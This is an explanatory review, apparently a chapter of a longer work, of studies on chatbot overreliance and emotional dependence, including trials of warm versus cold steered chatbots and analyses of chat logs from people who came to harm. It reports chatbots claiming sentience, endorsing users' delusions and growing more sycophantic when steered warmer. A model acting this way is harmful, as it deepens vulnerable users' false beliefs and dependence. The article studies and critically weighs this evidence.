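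When a chatbot makes few errors, relying on it too little can become a bigger problem than relying on it too much. Suppose a chatbot correctly answered 95% of questions like those Theta was asked, and people treated its answers exactly as Chen and colleagues' participants treated Theta's. They would score 68%, while someone who accepted every answer would score 95%. A warning that made people more suspicious of all the chatbot's answers could lower their scores further.

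It can therefore be reasonable to accept an answer that turns out to be wrong. If a source is nearly always right and a mistake would do little harm, checking every answer wastes time. A researcher who counts accepted errors will still record overreliance, even though the person's habit was sensible. The same habit would have produced a score of 50% with Theta.

Rare errors might also be harder to catch, since people who seldom find a mistake may stop looking for one. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Colombatto and colleagues tested this by varying the error rate. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the advice differed by chance between participants, but those who received more accurate advice weren't noticeably more willing to take it. However, they had only 40 questions in which to judge its accuracy, and it usually agreed with them.

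Quiz questions also don't test for the kind of error that could harm Ruth. The chatbot's reply about ibuprofen could be correct in general but dangerous for someone with her kidney disease. A more accurate model might be more likely to ask about her kidneys, but she couldn't tell from its score on questions about gorillas and jellyfish whether it had done so. She could also agree with every general statement in the reply and still have relied on it too much.

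## Trials lasting weeks on beliefs and emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot takes time to develop, and so may the belief that it is a friend. A short quiz can't show whether someone will become dependent, so researchers have begun to follow people for weeks or months. It is hard to tell whether seeing a chatbot as a friend leads to dependence, dependence leads people to see it as a friend, or the chatbot's warm manner produces both.

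These trials show that a chatbot's behaviour can change both what people believe about it and how attached they feel to it. But the researchers assigned people to chatbots or activities, not to beliefs, so the trials don't establish whether beliefs or attachment changed first.

### Friendship, trust and dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or to talk with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. The average score after the first week was only 1.45.

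At the end of the trial, participants also rated how they saw the chatbot. Those who saw it more as a friend reported more dependence (β = 0.04), as did those who trusted it more (β = 0.13). Each β coefficient is the difference in final dependence associated with a one-unit difference in the perception, among people with the same starting dependence and the same values on the model's other variables. If the unit is a point on the questionnaire, someone who scored three points higher on friendship would score only about 0.12 points higher on dependence. The relationship is also weak if the unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The coefficient for trust is about three times as large, but the two are comparable only if friendship and trust are in similar units.

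Fang and colleagues warn that these links should be seen as "generating hypotheses rather than testing them". They didn't vary the perceptions, and they asked about them only once, after any dependence had had four weeks to develop. A person who had come to need ChatGPT might well describe it as a trustworthy friend. The researchers also examined several perceptions but described only the statistically significant links, which makes it more likely that some arose by chance.

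People who thought the chatbot shared their emotions reported more dependence (β = 0.04), but those who thought it could recognise their distress and express concern about it spent more time with other people.

People randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot with a voice reported less dependence than those assigned to type, especially with the more expressive voice (β = −0.11), although this advantage faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a more human-like chatbot made people more dependent.

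The researchers adjusted that comparison for how long people used the chatbot, but the voices affected that time. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes typing. Adjusting for something the treatment changed loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that anything that makes a chatbot seem more human also makes people more dependent on it.

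### Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, social health, or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

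There was a pattern within the Replika group, however. People who had most wanted company or support on the first day anthropomorphised Replika more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a larger effect on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano tested whether anthropomorphism was the step in between. A one-unit increase in the desire to connect went with a 0.54-unit increase in anthropomorphism, and a one-unit increase in anthropomorphism went with a 0.30-unit increase in social impact. Multiplying the two gives the size of the indirect route:

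0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The total relationship between the desire to connect and social impact was 0.29, so the path through anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of it.

Participants rated how harmful or helpful the activity had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends. "Social impact" here means how far each rating was from neutral in either direction, so a high score does not necessarily indicate harm, and it does not measure dependence. When the researchers took direction into account, people who anthropomorphised Replika more tended to say that it had helped. A separate questionnaire about social health showed no clear relationship with anthropomorphism.

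The results from the word-game players are another reason for caution. Players who anthropomorphised the games more also reported more social impact, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to have changed many people's social lives. Some people probably give stronger answers to questionnaires whatever the subject, which would produce a link between the two ratings in both groups.

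Participants who wanted company more tended to anthropomorphise Replika more, but not the games. They had answered the questions about wanting company before they knew which activity they would get, so using Replika can't have caused their answers. The trial is therefore better evidence that people's needs shape their beliefs about a chatbot than that those beliefs change their lives.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using what they were assigned, and 65 people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 62% had kept playing after the trial. In the Replika group, 22% had kept using the chatbot, and six people were still using it when asked. Three weeks with a companion chatbot evidently doesn't make the average person dependent on it, but people who seek one out may be very different from people who use one because a researcher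 asked them to.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The largest of these studies, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how the chatbot behaved. Its two trials included a total of 3,534 adults in the UK. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The effects below come from the four-week trial unless stated otherwise.

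Kirk and colleagues varied their chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning displays of personality, emotion and personal interest that invite the user to bond with it. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, claimed to have had personal experiences, and acted invested in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal.

They could have written instructions telling the chatbot how friendly to be, but users can often talk a chatbot out of such instructions. Instead they changed the numbers inside the model. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers had LLMs write thousands of example conversations with a relationship-seeking reply and a reserved one. From these they worked out a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, that moves the model towards the first kind of reply when software adds it at one particular layer:

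new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the direction and strength of the steering. At +1 the software adds the whole vector and the chatbot is warmest, at 0 the model behaves as usual, and at −1 the software subtracts the vector and the chatbot is coldest. The trial also used +0.5 and −0.5. In simulated conversations where a user asked for a different style halfway through, strongly steered models kept their original style, while models given only written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale.

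The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five settings. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or UK politics, and whether the chatbot could use notes from their earlier conversations.

The main comparison is between the two warm settings and the two cold ones, so the effects are probably larger than they would be if people had switched from an ordinary chatbot to a warm one. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already somewhat warm. The model they steered, Llama 3.1, was also much smaller than the leading models of the time.

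### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Participants gave all the ratings below on scales from 0 to 100. The second column shows how much higher the average was with a warm chatbot than with a cold one.

| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot was more like a tool or a friend | 14.5 towards "friend" |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | 11.0 |
| How far the chatbot understood them and they felt connected to it | 10.3 |
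| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| How likely they were to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Whether AI assistants really are conscious and can feel | 4.9 |
| How far they relied on the chatbot or wanted to consult it between sessions | 2.7 |
| How helpful the chatbot was | 0.2, not a clear difference |

The change from tool towards friend was one of the largest in the trial, though on average people still placed the chatbot nearer to "tool". Most also still believed that AI isn't conscious. The difference of 4.9 points is in a score that combines a direct question about consciousness with questions about emotions, self-awareness, distress at insults and pleasure at being thanked. It took repeated conversations to produce this difference, since people who had only one session showed no clear difference a month later.

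A warm manner also led some people to a false belief. Half of the participants had a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, and among them, those with a warm version were 13.2 points more likely to think that it remembered. They may have taken its apparent interest in them as a sign that it knew them, much as ELIZA's users credited the program with insight they had supplied themselves.

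In the first session, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. They also felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on. But their sadness about the end of each week's conversations grew, and it grew faster with the warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a distinction in addiction research between "liking" something and "wanting" it, which usually go together but don't always.

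Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. They were also about to lose an enjoyable paid activity, which might explain some of the increase. But the loss of income can't easily explain the difference between the warm and cold groups, because it was the same for everyone.

To avoid relying on questionnaires alone, the researchers ended by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish straight away. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44% did it. They had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 versus 35.9 points), which suggests that the sadness ratings were meaningful. But people with warm chatbots were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. The rate was highest for a moderately warm chatbot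 and was also raised at the coldest setting.

The warm chatbots neither improved nor worsened people's emotional health or social lives over the month. Discussing emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the trial than discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations.

### One additional person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed. They drew one trend line for liking, based on how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot, and another for wanting, based on sadness when the week's conversations ended. This gave four groups:

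- For 45.2% of people, liking and wanting both rose.
- For 18.1%, both fell.
- For 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell.
- For 23.0%, liking fell while wanting rose. The researchers called this the dependency profile.

They then calculated a "number needed to harm", a medical measure of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected. It is 1 divided by the difference between the two groups' rates. For warm and cold chatbots it was 23, so the rates differed by about 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points.

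The one person in 23 is the difference between the warm and cold chatbots, and the dependency profile was much more common than that even with a cold one. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.28, where the odds are the number of people who have the profile divided by the number who don't. Together, the two figures imply that about 21% of people with a cold chatbot had the profile, compared with about 25% of those with a warm one. In a group of 23, that is roughly five people with the cold chatbot and six with the warm one.

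Combining a warm chatbot with emotional topics, which is probably closer to how people use companion chatbots, had a stronger effect. Compared with people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot, one additional person in 11 had the profile (about 27% versus 18%, by the same calculation).

The name "dependency profile" overstates what was measured. The profile depends only on the direction of the two lines, not on how far they moved or where they started. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 points out of 100 while they grew slightly bored with the chatbot could have the profile without being troubled. The evidence for the figure of 23 is also fairly weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, meaning a test for a difference only in the expected direction, and got a p-value of 0.025. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a borderline result.

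### Why the trial leaves the role of belief open

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how the chatbot behaved, then measured whether participants saw it as a friend and whether they felt sad when the conversations ended. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the chatbot's behaviour changed both outcomes, but it doesn't show that seeing the chatbot as a friend caused the sadness, because that belief wasn't randomly assigned.

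People's ratings of the chatbot as a tool or a friend had settled by the end of the first week, while their sadness continued to grow. This could happen if the belief came first and led to attachment, or if the chatbot's warm manner changed people's impressions quickly and their attachment slowly, without either affecting the other.

Attachment and friend ratings were both highest at the moderately warm setting (+0.5). At the warmest setting, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it, but belief that AI is really conscious kept rising with the chatbot's warmth. If that belief were the main source of attachment, the warmest chatbot should have produced the most attachment. So seeing a chatbot as a friend may matter more for attachment than thinking it can feel, which would fit the interviews with people who were attached to chatbots they didn't think had feelings.

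People can also become attached to a chatbot for reasons that don't depend on what they believe it is. When Kirk and colleagues tested the steered model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, its score rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very warm one, though both settings were slightly beyond the range used in the trial. People may have grown attached to the warm chatbots because they liked being told they were right.

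Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same chatbot for several weeks and randomly varying what they tell people about it, as framing experiments do in a single session. If one description made people less likely to see the chatbot as a friend and also left them less dependent a month later, that would be much better evidence that the belief affects dependence. Researchers could also test whether attachment changes beliefs by checking whether a rise in someone's attachment one week predicts a change in their beliefs the next.

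### Needs that come before the belief

Guingrich and Graziano's results suggest that what people want from a chatbot may come before what they believe about it. Two studies of the same group of people offer some support for this. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes, such as talking through a personal struggle or trying to make friends with the chatbot. The other 60 used AI as they normally would. The researchers matched the groups on gender, earlier AI use and whether people reported a mental health condition.

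Attachment rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. These percentages exaggerate the change, because moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% increase. The 33-percentage-point difference is also very uncertain, and could plausibly be anything from 2 to 64. Even so, 40% of the active users said at the end that they felt attached to their chatbot. One wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

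At the end of the study, 15% of each group (13 of the 89 active users and 9 of the 60 others) reported at least one symptom of dependence, such as withdrawal or loss of control, on a questionnaire. So people can become more attached to a chatbot over five weeks without becoming measurably more dependent on it, although a study of this size could easily miss a small increase.

Among the active users, those who came to see the chatbot as more human-like also tended to become more attached to it (r = 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Both changed over the same five weeks, so the correlation doesn't show which came first. The two groups' ratings are also not fully comparable, because active users rated the particular chatbot they had been given, while the others rated AI chatbots in general.

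A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the same people. The five weeks of assigned use had left no detectable difference between the groups, but people's motives for using AI at the end of those weeks predicted later problematic use. Those who had used AI at all for social reasons, such as relieving loneliness, scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use than those who hadn't. The result was similar for people who had used it to escape stress or other problems.

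Every kind of motive predicted problematic use, even the practical one of finding information. Suh and colleagues found that this was mostly because people with stronger motives were also more likely to use AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties. How often they used it explained much less. This resembles the drift from schoolwork to personal matters in the interviews by Vecchione and colleagues.

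The study tested motives, not beliefs, and it doesn't prove that the motives caused the problems. The researchers measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so some people may already have had the same difficulties a year earlier. Emotional use and problematic use also partly overlap, because the questionnaire they adapted counts turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of a problem. Still, a person who badly wants comfort could come both to see a chatbot as a friend and to depend on it. If that is common, correcting the belief would not change the need for comfort.

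People also bring beliefs from one chatbot to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.ai. The researchers then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot the team had built, and 84 finished. How people saw their own companion predicted how they saw the new one. Their ratings of the two chatbots differed at first but started to converge in the third week, though the researchers had given the new chatbot no particular personality.

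Hwang and colleagues propose that a user's beliefs about the chatbot lead to a feeling of relationship, then to more engagement and self-disclosure, and finally to attachment and dependence. They tested 840 versions of this sequence with different combinations of measures, and almost all were statistically significant. But this could simply mean that people who are enthusiastic about their companion rate everything highly. When the researchers swapped the two middle steps, about half of the sequences were no longer significant. Dependence came last in both orderings, so these tests didn't examine whether it could lead to the beliefs.

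When the researchers considered seven beliefs about the chatbot together, only agency, its perceived capacity to think, plan and communicate, was consistently related to the feeling of relationship. The perceived capacity to feel was not, which doesn't fit the prediction that people become emotionally dependent mainly because they think a chatbot has feelings.

### Disputes over what counts as dependence

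Some psychologists doubt that studies like these measure dependence or attachment. The review of 12 studies that Dolan covered, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, instead places people's involvement with robots and chatbots on a wide spectrum. The objection has some merit, because researchers use the same few words for different things. The table compares the researchers' measures with distress and difficulty controlling the need, the two parts of emotional dependence defined earlier.

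| Study | Distress without the chatbot | Difficulty controlling use |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in a separate questionnaire on problematic use |
| Kirk and colleagues | One statement about feeling sad | No |
| Chandra and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Suh and colleagues, main measure | No, because another questionnaire covered it | Partly, but not failed attempts to cut down |
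| Hwang and colleagues | Yes | Partly, as a growing urge to use it |

Kirk and colleagues' statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", is the furthest from the definition of dependence. A person can be sad when a good holiday ends without being dependent on holidays. Their trial shows that a warm chatbot makes people sadder when the conversations end, which could be an early sign of dependence but is far from dependence itself.

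"Attachment" is just as ambiguous. In Chandra and colleagues' study, 45 of the active users felt more attached to their chatbot by the end, but 21 of them denied that the attachment was *emotional*. Those 21 may have been attached to it as a useful tool.

Asking people directly whether they are dependent can produce conflicting answers. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 of them described themselves as dependent. But these 74 mostly disagreed with the statements in existing dependence questionnaires. Their typical response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the strongest disagreement available, the same as everyone else's.

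Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't match young people's experience. Another reading is that the questionnaires were right and these young people meant something else by "dependent". They mostly described using chatbots constantly, to save effort, and for work they would once have done themselves. One programmer's coding skills were fading, and a student had relied on AI to pass a maths class. Only five of the 74 mentioned uses related to companionship. Most of this sounds more like overreliance, meaning handing over tasks one should have kept, than emotional dependence.

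Relying on a chatbot for decisions and relying on it for emotional relief can overlap. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot both before making a decision and to feel better when anxious. A questionnaire limited to emotions would miss the need for help with decisions, and a group average could hide this participant's experience entirely.

Poor measurement undermines some findings more than others. If people's answers contain a lot of random error, the true relationship between seeing a chatbot as a friend and depending on it may be stronger than Fang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.04 suggests. If some people give high ratings to everything, it may be weaker. Kirk and colleagues' comparison is less vulnerable to both problems because random assignment should have spread such people evenly between the warm and cold chatbots, though it is unclear what to call the effect.

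These trials also include few seriously affected people, a problem better questionnaires wouldn't solve. In Suh and colleagues' follow-up, only 7 of 114 people scored above the midpoint for problematic use, and nobody came close to the maximum. Researchers studying severe cases have had to look elsewhere, including in the chat logs of people who came to harm.

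## Chat logs and forum posts from people in difficulty

Questionnaires may miss the beliefs that guide people during a conversation. A chat log records what the person and the chatbot wrote at the time, so researchers can use it to see how a belief takes shape, although they can't tell from it whether the person meant every word. Because logs are private, researchers mostly see the ones people choose to share, and those people may be very different from other users.

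### Nineteen people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, examines the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. In all of the logs, the user showed signs of delusional thinking, often with the chatbot's encouragement. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

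The researchers sought volunteers through social media, public announcements and word of mouth between September 2025 and January 2026. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

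The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, now an old model. They drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as an expression of romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot is sentient. An LLM then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored each code's fit from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

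To check the LLM's work, three people judged each of 560 messages. The LLM agreed with the majority 78% of the time. It found nearly everything the people found, but they accepted only 61% of its matches.

### What users and chatbots wrote about sentience

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient in their messages and expressed a bond with it. Fifteen expressed romantic interest in at least five messages. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was sentient, and on average it did so in 21% of its messages.

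The logs are much better evidence of what chatbots wrote than of what users believed. The code for users covers questions such as "Why do you feel angry?", which someone might ask in play or as a convenient way of speaking. In the check, people rejected 5 of the 12 messages that the LLM had matched to this code, but only 1 of the 14 that it had matched to the code for a chatbot claiming sentience. The selection of logs also weakens the finding about users. The researchers chose logs that showed delusions, and they counted treating the chatbot as sentient as delusional, so a log without such messages was less likely to be in the study.

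Moore and colleagues summarised each of the 19 logs as a whole. AI sentience was a main theme in 9 logs and pseudoscientific theories in 9, and some logs had both. One user, for example, came to believe that they had invented a way to travel faster than light.

The summaries also suggest how some of the beliefs began. One person started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. This second person seems to have drifted from pretending into believing, which is evidence against the idea that people engaged in make-believe can always step out of it.

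A third user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Because the user pasted the message in each time, the model could reproduce the personality without having kept anything from earlier conversations, so the user was producing the evidence for their own theory.

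Other participants' beliefs were less settled. One told the chatbot "you're just an AI", said it might have lied, and then promised to stand by it as a true friend would. Telling this person that the chatbot was an AI might have changed very little, since they had already said so themselves.

Besides the risk of dependence, believing that a chatbot was sentient led some participants to fear that the company would erase it. Moore and colleagues thought that this fear fed delusions about AI developers. One user believed they had to kill OpenAI's employees because, in their view, the company was committing genocide against sentient AI.

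### Romantic interest and the chatbot's next replies

The study's most striking figure concerns what happened after a user expressed romantic interest. According to the paper, the chatbot was then 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. But 3.9 is an odds ratio, and the chance itself can't have risen 3.9 times, because it was already high. The researchers estimated the usual chance of at least one such claim in three messages from the share of single messages, p, that contained one:

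chance in three messages = 1 − (1 − p)³

Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in about 24% of their own messages, which is 13% of all messages when the users' are included. The usual chance was therefore about 56% or 34%, depending on which share the researchers used. An odds ratio of 3.9 raises 56% to about 83%, or 34% to about 67%, so the chance at most doubled.

Even this smaller increase is partly due to how claiming sentience is defined. The code includes a chatbot writing "I love you", because the chatbot is attributing an emotion to itself. If a user declares their love and the chatbot returns it, the reply counts as both romance and a claim of sentience.

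The comparison was also with messages from all the logs, including those with little or no romance. Some users were in long romantic role plays, where declarations of love and talk of feelings would both be common. The two would then often appear close together even if no single declaration made much difference to the next reply. The chatbot may also have been the one to start such talk. Moore and colleagues found that messages affirming a relationship tended to appear close to claims of sentience, either before or after them.

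Still, there is little doubt that users' messages affected the replies. It is harder to tell whether the replies strengthened the users' beliefs. The figure of 3.9 doesn't address this, since it describes what the chatbot did after the user wrote, not what the user came to believe.

The same problem also affects the study's finding that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, were followed by more than twice as many further messages as other messages at the same relative point in a conversation. The calculation didn't adjust for differences between participants. Romance may keep people talking, or the people who had romantic conversations may have been the ones who had long conversations anyway. One person supplied 31% of all the messages in the study, and two people together supplied 48%, so a few users' habits could strongly affect the results.

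Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same participants' logs to look for influence in the other direction, from chatbot to user. They compared a statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other's delusional messages with one that left out that influence. The two-way model fitted much better. The statistic for the difference was 2,988, and about 8 would have met the usual threshold for significance. With around 390,000 messages, however, even a weak influence can produce a very large statistic, so this figure doesn't show how strong the influence was.

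The result is the best evidence so far that the loop Dohnány and colleagues simulated between two programs also occurs between people and chatbots, but it isn't proof. A chatbot's message might predict the user's next one because both were responding to the same story, or because the user was going to write it anyway. The two-way model also covered all kinds of delusions, though many were about the chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages and the users in 15% of theirs, so the chatbots were doing more than repeating what they had been told.

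Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial offers randomised evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can shift beliefs, but nothing in it resembled a delusional spiral.

### Why people say they use Character.AI

Most people who talk to companion chatbots have not reported any harm. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with user-created characters. Participants had used it for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters.

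When users had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, only 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words. Among those who had given another main reason, 46.8% used such terms.

Some people may have been reluctant to pick companionship from a list of reasons, but others probably had several reasons and could name only one. The way users describe a chatbot doesn't necessarily show what they believe about it either. Many Character.AI characters are written as friends or lovers, so a user who calls one "my boyfriend" may just be describing the character's role in a story.

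The researchers also obtained 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of the participants, 92.9% of whom had shared at least one conversation that an LLM classed as companionship. One conversation is a low threshold, because the average donor shared about 20 sessions. Donors had to install a browser extension and chose which conversations to share. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method to adjust for who donated, but this couldn't recover the conversations that donors held back.

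People who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, especially if they used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show whether companionship with a chatbot lowered people's well-being or low well-being led them to seek it.

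Much of the same team then followed Character.AI users for about a year in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 people, of whom 439 answered again. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number whose descriptions referred to companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). These are the same people both times, so the rise can't be due to others dropping out. However, the other 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and their views may have moved the other way.

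People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, and those who used them for companionship at the start later used them more intensively. This is roughly what we would expect if use and belief reinforce each other. But companionship is a kind of use and only partly reflects belief. A lasting condition, such as loneliness, could also increase both intensive use and use for companionship.

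Participants who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured all three at the same time, so people may instead have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of others.

### When companion use becomes harmful

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how often signs of reliance and signs of harm appear in people's chats with companion chatbots. The researchers surveyed 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to donate their chats, but 37 sent only screenshots. After the researchers removed transcripts that were entirely role play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 people.

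Between three and five people coded each transcript for 14 behaviours related to "emotional overreliance", which is closer in meaning to emotional dependence than to accepting wrong answers. They separately coded 35 kinds of harm, and counted a harm only if it was linked to the chatbot. For example, a user's grief about a divorce would not count unless the chatbot had contributed to it.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). The behaviours were usually brief and occurred in 9.8% of all user messages. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of those messages.

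The most common behaviour, found in 58 transcripts, was treating the chatbot as a companion with experiences of its own. Only 12 transcripts in the whole study showed harm, so at least 46 of these 58 did not. This suggests that treating a chatbot as a friend is a poor warning sign on its own. Users who do so may not always believe that the chatbot has experiences. One user asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy", which sounds more like a game than a misconception.

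The 63.2% figure is therefore a poor measure of how common dependence is. Another of the behaviours it includes is simply sharing details of one's private life. In 16 transcripts (14%), people turned to the chatbot for comfort or emotional support. The researchers coded this as emotional dependence, but it need not be distressing or hard to control. Only one transcript showed someone compulsively returning to the chatbot.

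The 12 cases of harm don't fit a single explanation. One woman felt guilty for not spending more time with Alaric, a chatbot she treated as a romantic partner, which makes most sense if she thought it could miss her. A man whose wife had been unfaithful was furious when his Replika responded by asking his name, and demanded that it "pretend" to be human for once. He evidently knew it wasn't human but was hurt anyway. A third user was sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else. She seems to have understood what the chatbot was, and that was part of what upset her.

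Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often each behaviour occurred alongside a harm. Emotional dependence occurred with a harm 25 times, but in 11 of these cases the harm was "dependency", so the lists of behaviours and harms partly overlap. Most of these chats can't show how a belief develops over time. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half had a history spanning about two and a half hours or less. Any harm that a user didn't mention to the chatbot would also be missing from the counts.

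The researchers tested whether LLMs could find the 14 behaviours automatically. The models did well on most of them. Among the behaviours they could detect satisfactorily, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion was the hardest. Moore and colleagues had similar trouble with their code for treating a chatbot as sentient. Affection and concern look much the same in writing whether or not the writer believes anyone is receiving them.

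### Posts about dependency

For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities. r/ChatbotAddiction is largely for people trying to control their chatbot use, while r/AIDangers is more about the risks of AI to society. The researchers used LLMs to develop 14 themes and assign one main theme to each post.

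Of the 1,185 posts, 14.9% were mainly about addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships, and 12.9% were about relapse, recovery and support. Together with posts about coping and harm to mental health, these made up the 38.6% grouped as "self-regulation difficulties". The percentages depend heavily on how many posts came from each community, because someone worried about human extinction is unlikely to be writing about their own relapse. They don't measure how common dependency is among chatbot users.

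The posts are more useful for showing how people explain their attachment. One person had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot and thought staying with one consistent companion had strengthened the bond. Others felt manipulated or bereaved when an update changed how their chatbot behaved. Someone else stopped using their chatbot because their mental health was too fragile for what they called a "toxic relationship simulator". This person presumably didn't mistake the chatbot for a partner, since they called it a simulator, but they still felt the need to stop.

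People who join a forum about addiction may learn to explain their habits as addiction, so it is hard to tell how much of these accounts reflects what happened and how much reflects the forum's way of talking. These people have also recognised a problem, so their posts reveal little about people who depend on a chatbot and see nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's estimate and selection bias

OpenAI can examine a much wider range of users than any of these researchers can. In October 2025 it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. Platformer reported that the company estimated that 0.15% of users in any given week "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

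According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, the estimate came from OpenAI's internal analysis of conversations, and the company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure. The Decoder adds that OpenAI called its figures rough, and that people counted as attached may also be counted in its estimates for suicidal thoughts or psychosis. It describes the 0.15% as showing signs of "emotional dependence", which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. The estimate would also miss anyone attached to ChatGPT who doesn't show it in what they write.

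The results in the table range from 0.15% to 100%. They measure different things, but much of the gap comes from selection bias, which arises when the people in a study differ systematically from the people it is used to describe.

| Source | Who or what could be counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions | All wrote messages treating the chatbot as sentient |
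| Nguyen and colleagues | 114 transcripts donated by companion users | 51% treated the chatbot as a genuine companion |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 regular users of Character.AI | 51% described the chatbot as a friend, companion or similar |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,185 posts in two forums about AI's harms | 15% were mainly about addiction or dependency |
| Platformer, on OpenAI's estimate | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week | 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment |

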